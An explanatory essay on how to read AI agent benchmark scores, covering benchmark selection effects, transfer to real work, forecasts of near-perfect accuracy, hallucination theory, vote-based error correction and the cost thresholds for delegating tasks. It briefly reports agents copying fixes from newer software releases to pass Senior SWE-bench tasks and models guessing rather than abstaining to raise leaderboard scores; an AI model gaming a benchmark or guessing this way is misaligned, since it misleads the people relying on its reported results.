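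Benchmarks can also make agents look better than they would be at work. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* points out that most benchmarks test one task at a time, while office workers handle dozens. Computer-using agents' completion rate fell from 16.7% to 8.7% when researchers gave them many tasks at once. Agents can also do the parts of a project well but deliver a poor final product. In *DeliverBench*, Claude Opus 5 averaged 88.4 out of 100 for its intermediate work on a financial investigation, but its final package scored 54.6. All seven agents tested averaged at least 11 points lower for final delivery than for intermediate work.

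The main weakness of the level reading is that it treats an average as if it applied to every task. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which presents a coding assistant, reports five attempts by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Result over five attempts | Tasks |
|---|---|
| passed every time | 39 |
| passed sometimes | 31 |
| failed every time | 19 |

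The overall success rate was 62.2%, but few tasks had a success rate near 62%. A user who knew which 39 tasks the agent could do might hand those over and do the rest themselves. But those tasks are hard to identify, because an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will still pass it five times in a row 59% of the time. Some of the 39 are therefore probably less reliable than they look.

Success rates also vary by type of work. In *EverydayBench*, GPT-6 Astra passed 49% of all tasks but 77% of those that asked for a customised deliverable. The published rates imply only 13 such tasks, so the difference is weak evidence about where to use the agent.

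A success rate depends on how the test is run. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scored Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to 615 business questions at 88.4% under the standard rule, but at 49.6% when the whole answer had to be right. GPT-6 Sol's pass rate on *EverydayBench* rose with reasoning effort, from 29.9% at low effort to 45.5% at maximum effort.

An even larger correction came from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. On Princeton's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher with the Claude Code harness than with the one the researchers had been using. With Claude Code, it scored 77.8% under automatic grading and 95.5% after the researchers fixed grading errors by hand, and they declared the benchmark solved. Someone relying on the earlier score could have rejected an agent that was able to do nearly all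 of the tasks.

The level reading is still right for a company deciding whether to hand over work today. But the company should use a score for the agent it would buy, measured on similar work, with the harness and acceptance standard it would use. By January 2026, the scores behind the 70% headline no longer described the best agents on sale.

### The trend reading

A company that spends a year reorganising its work around AI will end up using next year's agents, so the rate of improvement can matter more to it than the current score. The best result on the Remote Labor Index grew sixfold in about eight months, and METR's time horizon has been doubling every few months. On this view, the rise in TheAgentCompany's best score from 24.0% to 30.3% in five months matters more than the score itself.

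That rise is weak evidence by itself. It amounts to 11 more completed tasks out of 175, and each score has a standard error of more than 3 points as an estimate of success on similar tasks. The newer models also ran on a newer version of the harness, which may account for some of the gain.

It also gives little indication of when Song's prediction will come true. If the log-odds of success kept rising at the pace of those five months, the best agent would reach 90% in about April 2029. If they had risen as fast as on SWE-bench Pro, an agent would have reached 90% by about March 2026. Both dates are consistent with confidence that it is "just a matter of time".

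*Claw-Eval* makes a better comparison, because it runs new models and their predecessors on the same tasks under the same rules, three times each:

| Models | Solved at least once in three attempts | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, then 4.8 | 80.8%, then 91.3% | 70.8%, then 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4, then GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.8%, then 84.3% | 60.2%, then 62.9% |

Both models improved, but their scores for solving a task at least once rose by two to three times as many points as their scores for solving it every time. The share of tasks that Claude never solved fell by more than half, while the share it failed at least once fell by only about 15%. Users who need every attempt to work therefore gained much less than those who can make several attempts and keep the best.

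Sometimes the trend is flat. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%. When the whole answer had to be right, Fable 5 scored 50.9% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 49.6%. Both differences are well within the margin of error. The benchmark consists of questions about business cases, so agents could still have improved at longer work that requires tools.

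Reading a moderate success rate as part of a trend makes sense for planning, because a score can be out of date before a company acts on it. But expected improvement doesn't make a weak agent usable now, and a company that relies on the trend continuing needs some reason to think the trend will apply to its own work.

### The selection reading

Researchers often choose tasks that current agents fail, so a low first score partly reflects how hard they made the test. Few papers describe this as openly as *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026). The researchers gave an agent ten simple jobs in business software, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest supplier, and it reliably scored above 80%. They then made the tasks harder "in order to challenge the agent", with at least five decisions and five constraints in each. The agent's performance fell sharply, but many of the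 new tasks were also difficult for people to work out without a computer.

A low score can be a selling point for a benchmark. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* combines eight tests into one index, on which the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scores 23.62. *ITBench-AA* (2026), from Artificial Analysis and IBM, states in its title that leading models score below 50% on its tasks, which involve finding the causes of faults in computer systems. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) cites a best score of under 40% as a sign that the benchmark is still challenging and separates models well. These qualities are useful in a benchmark, but they make its average score a poor estimate of how well agents do on work in general.

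Filtering can also create an apparent improvement. Suppose someone ran the *KISS Sorcar* agent once on each of its 89 tasks and kept only the tasks it failed. They would keep the 19 it always failed and, on average, about 15 of the 31 it sometimes failed. The agent's starting score on these tasks would be 0% by construction. If its observed success rates are its true ones, it would score between 15% and 22% on its next attempt without having improved. Measuring the first score with fresh attempts avoids this error, but the new benchmark would still leave out about 55 tasks, most of which the agent can do every time.

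TheAgentCompany is a less clear case of selection. Xu and colleagues used US government data to find occupations with many workers and high pay, then chose a software company as a setting that covered several of them. They put deliberate traps into some administrative and human resources tasks, but they describe no step where they discarded tasks that agents passed, and they left out creative work that was hard to grade. The low first score is therefore probably better evidence of what agents could do at the time than a score on a filtered benchmark would be.

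The selection reading could also explain fast rises. Once a benchmark becomes well known, developers can train models on similar tasks, and the score may then rise faster than ability at other work. Xu and colleagues found that agents did better at software engineering than at administration and finance, which many people would find easier. They suggested a similar explanation, that developers had concentrated on coding because it has prominent benchmarks and a large amount of public code to train on. The gain in coding would still be real, but it would not carry over to tasks such as filling in spreadsheets.

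Some gains aren't real improvements. Snorkel AI found that agents were consistently copying fixes from newer releases of the software on Senior SWE-bench, one of the eight tests in its index, and dropped five tasks from the score. For its tests of knowledge work, it keeps the tasks used for official scores private and replaces the public ones about every six months. This makes it harder to train a model on the answers, but no harder to train it on the same kind of task.

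Selection can account for a low initial success rate, but not for all of the later gains. If a new model passes tasks that an older one failed, in the same harness and without having seen the answers, it is better at those tasks. How far the improvement extends to work outside benchmarks remains an open question.

### Does progress carry over to real work?

The writer Ramez Naam argues that it carries over much less than most people assume. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, he uses figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, he puts the time horizon at about nine minutes for Google's research work and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools, which makes it higher than the one the company reports.

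He compares these figures with estimates based on METR's benchmark. METR hasn't measured every new model, so the estimates use a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. The estimates are about nine hours, or 33 times the horizon for OpenAI's work, and about six hours, or 41 times the horizon for Google's. By the same comparison, the original forecast in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, was more than 100 times too long.

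Naam recognises that exponential growth can quickly make up for a low starting level, since even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. His more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicted, so the gap is widening. He blames the bias of benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks that a program can grade.

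Part of the gap exists because METR measures how long a task takes a skilled programmer who may be new to the project, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. Dividing the gaps by ten leaves factors of about three and four. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would close these in six or seven months, compared with about a year and a half for the full gaps. These estimates assume that real work follows METR's trend, which Naam disputes.

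Measuring at 80% success also makes the gap look larger. In OpenAI's September figures, success fell slowly as tasks got longer. If a curve like METR's fits them, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon about 16 minutes, a ratio of eight, compared with four in METR's original study. At 50% success, the gap for OpenAI would therefore be about 16-fold instead of 33-fold. That is still large, and a user who needs dependable work has good reason to care about the 80% figure.

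Naam's evidence on speed is weaker. On METR's trend, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.2 in four months, so even no growth would mean little more than one missed doubling. The tasks also aren't fixed. Staff probably give agents harder work as the models improve, so the success rate at a given length could stay flat while the agents get better. The rate could also rise without the agents improving if people start handing over more routine work. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to run old and new models on the same sample of its real tasks.

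AI with a short horizon can still speed up research, because people can divide a project into short tasks and check the results. Naam himself mentions METR's investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's internal measure of AI capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. But Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

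Naam has good grounds for saying that a benchmark horizon of nine hours isn't equivalent to nine hours of a researcher's work, and allowing for expertise doesn't remove the whole gap. Supporting his claim that the gap keeps widening would require a longer data series and a fixed set of tasks.

### Forecasters and benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several tests as of June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score was then about 7%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7%, and it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on only one test, which measured resistance to deliberately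 misleading images.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

This record is a good reason not to assume that a benchmark score of 30% will stay low for long. It is weaker evidence against Naam, because it comes mostly from tests with clear answers, where he agrees that progress has been fast. Forecasters also sometimes predict too much. By Naam's figures, the forecast in *AI 2027* was much too high for real work, although *AI 2027* had warned that times on METR's tasks might differ greatly from times in real work. Forecasters can underestimate scores and still overestimate usefulness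 if scores rise faster than usefulness.

### Telling the readings apart

For any particular score, some further observations would show which reading fits best:

| Observation | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Failures look finished, or finding them costs as much as doing the work | level: the agent isn't usable yet |
| The agent passes the same tasks every time, and users can tell which ones | against the level reading: the agent is usable for part of the work |
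| New models do better on the same tasks in the same harness, including on tasks solved every time | trend |
| The authors discarded tasks that agents passed, or skilled people also score low | selection: the test was built to be hard |
| Scores rise on public tasks but not on new private ones | selection: training aimed at the benchmark |
| Success on a fixed sample of real jobs rises as fast as the benchmark score | trend, and it carries over to work |

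TheAgentCompany mostly supports the level reading for the agents of May 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually failed by a wide margin, and TheAgentCompany doesn't appear to have removed the easy tasks. But it has no human baseline to show how hard the tasks are, and no repeated attempts to show which ones the agent could do reliably.

We won't know how today's agents would do on the benchmark until someone runs them on it. Xu and colleagues made the tasks and software public, and one attempt at all 175 tasks would cost about $735 at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of about $4.20 per task. Rerunning Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same harness as a new model would show how much of any gain came from the model rather than the harness.

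## Will accuracy approach 100 per cent?

People who forecast near-perfect AI mean different things by it. Some expect chatbots to stop making false statements, some expect agents to act consistently, and some expect workers to accept most of what a model writes. The deadlines for two forecasts about false statements have already passed. The most detailed projection, from MIT, is a success rate of 88 to 97% on written answers to work tasks by 2030.

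### Forecasts since 2023

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, wrote on X that hallucinations by large language models would be "largely eliminated by 2025". A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. The journalism site Nieman Lab reported that the post led to a proposed bet among AI experts on how long it would take to reduce hallucinations. That August, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that some specialists thought the problem might never be solved. In April 2024 a former Google researcher still expected a solution soon, according to Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024).

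Suleyman didn't define "largely", but his forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues wrote in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025) that hallucinations were "still present in the latest models". They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Fortune (2026) reports that the consulting firm Deloitte produced two government reports full of fabrications in 2025, and that a law firm apologised for invented citations in a bankruptcy case. Such incidents don't show whether hallucinations became rarer per answer, since more people may have been using the tools.

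Suleyman's forecast also covered only false statements. An agent can fail a task without saying anything untrue, so fewer hallucinations would not by themselves bring success rates close to 100%.

Mustafa Suleyman has been more cautious about how reliable agents will be. The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed for reliable AI actions* reports that, after becoming head of AI at Microsoft, he said AI would need two more model generations and up to 100 times as much computing power to act consistently. In *Agents of action*, he predicted that AI in 2025 would be "way smarter and more accurate" and would start to act on users' behalf. When Bloomberg (2025) asked him in December 2025 about Copilot Actions, a Microsoft agent that clicks and types in a web browser, he replied, "It doesn't always get it right."

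OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which allows a rough check of the forecast about model generations. Astra was much more consistent than its predecessors on the Thinkingbox support requests, but on more than half of them it still failed at least one of 20 attempts. Suleyman could argue that his condition of 100 times more computing power hasn't yet been met, since a model's name doesn't show how much went into it.

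### The MIT survey

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech group, examined whether AI takes over work suddenly or gradually. In a crashing wave, models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks, while in a rising tide they improve slowly at many tasks at once. The study found mostly a rising tide.

The researchers started with O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, which lists 18,786 tasks. GPT-4 picked out the 11,768 tasks on which it estimated a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 then turned these into realistic scenarios of about 150 words, each containing all the information needed for an answer. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 responded to the scenarios with answers of up to 700 words each.

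People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers to a scenario. The researchers didn't tell them that AI had written the answers. Ratings ran from 1, for work that someone would have to redo from scratch, to 9, for better than average human work. A 7 meant the answer was minimally sufficient and needed no edits. In the main results, a rating of 7 or more counts as a success.

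On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate was roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 and above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Raising the standard lowers the rates considerably. The published coefficients for all models from 2025, including weaker ones, imply the following rates for a task of that length:

| Standard | Success rate |
|---|---|
| minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 65% |
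| average human quality (8 or more) | 55% |
| better than average (9) | 31% |

Success also varied by occupation, from 47% on legal tasks to 73% on the written part of installation, maintenance and repair. Managers' tasks were near the bottom, at 53% in Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026), which covered the first version of the study.

### From April to July

The study first came out in early April 2026, and a revised version followed on 21 July. Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow’s Workforce?*, gives the main figures from the first version:

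| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | more than 3,000 | more than 6,000 |
| Ratings | more than 17,000 | more than 60,000 |
| Projected success, minimally sufficient quality | 80% to 95% by 2029 | 88% to 97% by 2030 |

The July projection looks more optimistic mostly because it extends a year further. In its fitted trend, the odds of success grow by about half every year, so one more year would raise a success rate of 80% to 86%, and one of 95% to 97%.

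The revision more than tripled the number of ratings but included no models newer than August 2025. The larger sample makes the estimates for the models it covers more precise, but it can't show whether the trend has continued since then.

### Why longer tasks were barely harder

Murray's *How will AI automation hit* reports that success in the study fell by only six to seven percentage points when tasks became ten times longer. In the published regression, a tenfold increase in length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.76, so a success rate of 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) falls to 53% (about 1.15 to 1). The same regression gives success rates of about 65% on half-hour tasks and 54% on 25-hour tasks. The fall is much steeper on METR's tasks, where doubling the length halved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's odds of success.

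The task lengths are workers' estimates, which most gave after reading the AI answers. Errors in these estimates would flatten the relationship, because some short tasks would be counted as long and some long tasks as short. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that the estimates would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's steep curve into theirs. They consider errors of that size implausible.

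A more likely explanation is that the long tasks in this survey don't require long work from the model. Whether a job would take a person 30 minutes or three days, the model reads one short scenario and writes at most 700 words. It doesn't carry out a series of actions in which an early mistake could spoil later ones. The researchers point to the kind of task, since METR mostly uses software problems with a definite right answer, while theirs are often open-ended.

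For the same reason, a projection from this survey does not apply to agents. An agent entering expense claims has to find the right policy, work through dozens of records and leave the ledger in the correct state. In the survey, a model would get the relevant facts in the prompt and describe how to handle the claims. A worker might reasonably accept that description even if an agent following it would open the wrong file. Workers may also miss a detail the model made up, because the scenario is fictional and they have no records to check it against.

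The ratings may be too harsh in other cases. Workers rated only AI answers, so the study doesn't show how often they would have accepted a colleague's. If experienced people reject some good answers, no model can reach 100% on this scale.

Mertens told Murray that readers shouldn't interpret a success rate as the share of tasks that companies can or should automate today. The rate also doesn't cover the 37% of O*NET tasks that GPT-4 excluded at the start, many of them physical.

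### Extending the trend

Two of the study's figures are enough for a simple extrapolation. The calculation below is an illustration, not the researchers' model. It assumes that log-odds keep rising at the pace from 60% to 70%. Between the middles of the two quarters, 1.25 years apart, base-10 log-odds rose from 0.176 to 0.368, so

yearly rise = (0.368 − 0.176) ÷ 1.25 ≈ 0.153

By the start of 2030, another 4.4 years later, log-odds would be about 1.04, which means odds of 11 to 1, or a success rate of about 92%. The success rate would reach 99% in about 2036 and 99.9% in about 2042, and each further nine would take another six and a half years.

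These dates depend heavily on the two starting values, which the study's summary gives only as "roughly 60%" and "above 70%". Changing them by two points has a large effect:

| Success in mid-2024, then mid-2025 | Start of 2030 | 99% reached | 99.9% reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58%, then 72% | 96% | end of 2032 | 2037 |
| 60%, then 72% | 94% | 2034 | 2039 |
| 60%, then 70% | 92% | 2036 | 2042 |
| 62%, then 70% | 89% | 2038 | 2046 |
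| 62%, then 68% | 84% | 2043 | 2054 |

The forecast for 2030 varies by 12 points, but the date for reaching 99.9% varies by 17 years. The study's coefficients give more exact starting rates of 59.9% and 71.4% for tasks of an hour and a half. From these, the forecast is 94% at the start of 2030, 99% in 2034 and 99.9% in 2040.

The shape of the curve is just as uncertain. All of the following assumptions fit the same two values of 60% and 70%:

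| Assumption | Start of 2030 | 99% reached | 99.9% reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| success rises by 8 points every year | 100% | 2029 | 2029 |
| log-odds rise steadily | 92% | 2036 | 2042 |
| failures fall by the same proportion every year | 89% | 2040 | 2050 |
| log-odds rise steadily, but workers reject 10% of good answers | 87% | never | never |

The first assumption can't hold for long, because it would soon take success above 100%. The other three are all reasonable, and their projections for 2030 differ by only five percentage points. Whether models will reach 99% depends on which one is right, and we can't tell that from data between 60% and 70%. Mertens and colleagues tried another curve and got similar projections, but they warn that the choice of curve could matter much more close to 100%.

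They also call their projection an upper bound, because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. Larger models may become too expensive, and improvements in algorithms and chips may slow down. These are good reasons to expect slower progress, but the survey can't rule out faster progress. Failures in the survey halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, according to Murray, while on the software benchmarks they halved in four to ten months. If developers put as much effort into ordinary office writing as they have into code, the survey's trend could speed up.

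New ratings could test the trend well before 2030. If log-odds have kept rising at the same pace, the best models of late 2026 should succeed on about 78% of the 90-minute tasks. A result near 85% would mean that progress has sped up, while a result near 72% would mean that it has almost stopped.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI development at Tesla, argues that the last few per cent take so long because each nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. He called this a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Getting from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%, so a demonstration that works nine times out of ten is only the start of building a dependable product.

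Karpathy's main example was self-driving cars, which performed impressively in demonstrations long before companies could offer them to the public. He expected agents to take about a decade. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, points out that Karpathy has a demanding definition of an agent, as something close to an employee or intern a company would hire. Karpathy's forecast therefore doesn't rule out near-perfect accuracy on narrow tasks much sooner.

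The march of nines is nearly the same curve as the steady rise in log-odds, because each nine raises the log-odds by about the same amount. The difference is that Karpathy measures progress against work instead of years. In his account, each nine takes the same amount of work, so developers who do the same amount of work every year will add nines at regular intervals. If they keep increasing their spending and staff, they will add them faster.

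The argument is a rule of thumb from engineering, and nobody has measured how much work each additional nine (a tenfold cut in failures) takes for agents. Measuring this would require a benchmark with thousands of tasks and almost no wrong answer keys, since otherwise the last failures would mostly be errors in the test. The time per nine has varied widely between fields. Errors on ImageNet fell at a rate of one nine in about six years, and failures on SWE-bench Verified have fallen about twice as fast.

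The work needed to add each nine probably depends on why the remaining failures happen. If they have many unrelated causes, developers have to find and fix them one by one, and the rarest take the longest to find. Karpathy was describing this case when he spoke of separate pockets of behaviour that need patching. But many failures can also share a cause, so that one fix removes many of them. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose 36 points with a different harness, which shows how much can change without a new model, although a gain in points isn't a count of nines.

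Developers might also choose to stop short of 100%. Researchers at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy argue that improving an AI system further can cost more than it is worth, as Krass explains. A company may then prefer to automate most of a task and leave the rest to people. Accuracy could then level off at 97% or 99% even if a higher rate were technically possible.

### Questions without an answer

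Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason why some errors should persist in a base model, which is a language model that has learned from a large collection of text but has had no further training. They compare producing true statements with recognising them. Suppose a program receives a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and has to sort them. A language model can do this by accepting every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

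error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V ÷ E − δ

The error rate on the left is the share of the model's statements that are false. V is the number of possible valid statements, E is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated.

Birthdays show how the formula works. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so V ÷ E is tiny, and Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after this first stage of training. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, nothing in it distinguishes the right date from the others, so the model's sorting error rate for claims about that birthday is close to 50%. By the formula, the model will be wrong almost every time it states the date.

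The researchers also estimate how common such errors should be. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a text is a standard estimate of the share missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. More training on the same text doesn't remove this limit, because the text doesn't contain the missing dates.

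This limit applies to models that always give an answer. A model can avoid the errors by saying "I don't know". It would never be wrong if it said this every time, but it is more useful if it answers the questions it knows and abstains on the rest. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how benchmarks score answers.

Suppose a test asks for 1,000 birthdays and two models both know 900 of them. One model guesses the other 100 and on average gets less than one right, since each guess has about a 1 in 365 chance. The other model says it doesn't know. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers will on average put the guesser very slightly ahead, even though it makes about 100 false statements and the other model makes none. If a wrong answer instead lost nine points and a right one earned one point, answering would raise a model's score on average only when it was more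 than 90% sure.

Abstaining reduces false statements without increasing the number of completed tasks. In the birthday test, both models remain at about 90% accuracy. Whether accuracy can approach 100% on a test with unanswerable questions therefore depends on how the grader scores a refusal. In tau-bench, an agent passes many airline tasks by refusing a request that the rules forbid, so a perfect score is possible.

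Agents can also do more than answer from memory. They can search for a birthday, or ask the finance director for the current hotel limit if it isn't in the expense folder. The theorem still applies to models that can search, but searching changes which questions they can answer. The only lasting limit is information that can't be found anywhere or that nobody is available to provide.

An earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala is a poor basis for claims about truth. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, it defines a hallucination as a statement from outside the kind of documents the model learned from. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 work is more relevant because it can count false statements as errors.

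### A million steps without an error

The strongest evidence that an unreliable model can produce nearly perfect work comes from an experiment with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. When leading models had to write out the whole solution, they usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks and failed with more. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved it with 20 disks using a small model, GPT-4.1-mini.

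Their system, MAKER, makes a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contains the current position, the previous move and the strategy for solving the puzzle. The system asks for the same move several times and treats the answers as votes, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with chance p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the winning answer is right with chance

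pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The whole puzzle succeeds with that chance raised to the power of the number of moves. For a model that gets 99% of single moves right, a few more votes make an enormous difference:

| Votes ahead (k) | Chance that one move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
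| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes per step. About one in a thousand of GPT-4.1-mini's short answers was wrong, and a lead of three votes was enough for the full run to finish without a wrong move.

The result contradicts the claim that small errors must add up to failure on long tasks. But the puzzle met several conditions that office work often doesn't.

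The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, so the model never had to plan. This division also limited the cost. If each request covered many moves, the model would rarely produce the same correct sequence several times, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per request.

Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If there is only one possible wrong answer, the model has to be right more than half the time. For a model that is right 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes lowers accuracy to 23%.

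The mistakes also have to differ between attempts. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, though, some moves were much harder than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared mistakes, the system threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (pieces of words), because those often came from confused reasoning.

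Finally, the system has to recognise when two answers agree. It checked whether the moves were identical, which is easy when an answer consists of a disk and two pegs. But two good summaries for a finance director will almost never match word for word. The researchers suggest using a language model to judge whether such answers mean the same thing, though it could also make mistakes.

In the expense task, an agent could read each receipt several times and vote on the amount, which would remove most random copying errors. But if it opens the old travel policy on every attempt, it will get the same wrong hotel limit each time, and voting won't correct it. Voting also could not have fixed the 147 Thinkingbox requests that GPT-6 Astra failed every time, because none of its attempts produced a correct result.

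## What success rate is high enough to hand over a task?

An agent can save money even if its success rate is well below 100%, provided someone can catch its mistakes cheaply enough. In the invented expense task, suppose a person would charge $100 to enter the March claims and an agent's attempt costs $5. Whether the agent is worth using then depends on its success rate, the cost of checking its ledger and the damage a wrong ledger would do.

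### When someone checks every result

Suppose the finance director checks every ledger, and a person does the work again whenever the agent has failed. Let A be the cost of an attempt, C the cost of a check, H the cost of human work and p the success rate. The average cost of a finished ledger is

A + C + (1 − p) × H

which is less than H when

p > (A + C) ÷ H

If an attempt by the agent costs $5, a check costs $20, and paying a person to do the task costs $100, the agent saves money when it succeeds more than 25% of the time. Each success saves $100, which pays for four attempts and four checks. If a check costs $60, the threshold rises to 65%.

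Patwardhan and colleagues use the same formula to estimate the time saved on GDPval tasks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, works through their figures for GPT-5. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, and GPT-5 writes a draft in about 4.5 minutes, so the threshold is about 28%. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time, so using the model saves only about 44 minutes per task, or 11%.

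That estimate assumes the expert starts again after every failed draft. If the expert could instead fix each one instantly, the task would take about 114 minutes, which is 3.6 times as fast as working without the model. The real figure probably lies between these extremes. OpenAI claimed a speed-up of about 100 times in its announcement, but *Counting the Bandages* points out that this includes only the model's time.

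The agent could also try again after a failure. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares models with human experts by the expected cost of one correct solution. If attempts are independent and someone checks each one, that cost is (A + C) ÷ p, which gives the same threshold of 25%. At a 50% success rate, retrying costs $50 per finished ledger, compared with $75 if a person takes over after the first failure. But attempts often aren't independent, and if the agent fails a task every time, retrying only increases the cost.

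### When nobody checks

Without a check, each failure causes a loss L, which includes the cost of putting things right later. The average cost of a ledger is A + (1 − p) × L, so the agent saves money when

p > 1 − (H − A) ÷ L

For a loss of $1,000 per error, the threshold is 90.5%. For a loss of $10,000, it is about 99%.

Passing this threshold is not a reason to stop checking. At 90.5% success and a loss of $1,000, a ledger costs an average of $100 without checks and $34.50 with them. Checking stops paying for itself only when the failure rate drops below C ÷ (L − H):

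| Loss per error | Agent with checks beats a person above | Agent without checks beats a person above | Checking stops paying above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 25% | 52.5% | 80% |
| $1,000 | 25% | 90.5% | 97.8% |
| $10,000 | 25% | 99.05% | 99.8% |

### When the assumptions fail

Both rules assume that people make no mistakes, and the first also assumes that the check finds every error. If the check misses a share m of the errors, the first rule becomes

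p > 1 − (H − A − C) ÷ ((1 − m) × H + m × L)

Even a small m can make a large difference. These are the thresholds for the $5 attempt and $20 check when one assumption changes at a time:

| Change | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| none | 25% |
| repairing a failure costs half as much as doing the work | 0% |
| repairing a failure costs one and a half times as much as doing the work | 50% |
| the check rejects 10% of good ledgers | 28% |
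| the check misses 10% of errors, at $1,000 each | 61% |
| the check misses 10% of errors, at $10,000 each | 93% |
| people get 5% of ledgers wrong, at $1,000 each | 17% |

With half-price repairs, the agent saves money even if every attempt fails, because the attempt, check and repair together cost $75. But if the check misses one expensive error in ten, most of the benefit of checking is lost.

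The last row makes the agent look better than it should, because it compares a checked agent with an unchecked person. The finance director could check the person's ledger too. If nobody checks either of them and people get 5% of ledgers wrong, the thresholds in the second rule fall by five points, to 85.5% and about 94%. As the loss per error grows, the threshold approaches the person's accuracy of 95%.

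Each of these thresholds applies to one kind of task. An agent that averages 60% across tasks may be well above the threshold for copying receipts and well below the one for judging exceptions to the travel policy.

### What an attempt costs

An AI agent's attempt at a task often costs much less than human work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculated from METR's data that successful runs at a model's 50% time horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and found that this share has not risen as models improved. The figure leaves out failed runs. If those cost the same as successful ones, each success at that horizon costs about 6% of what a person would cost, excluding the cost of checking the work. Ord raises the possibility that costs grow faster than time horizons, in which case the best agents would become less competitive with people even as they handled longer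 tasks.

An agent's attempt can cost nearly as much as paying a person to do the task. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and completed 20.6% of the tasks. The median task takes a person 1.6 hours, which would cost about $80 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour. Even if checking its work were free, the agent would need to succeed about 90% of the time to break even.

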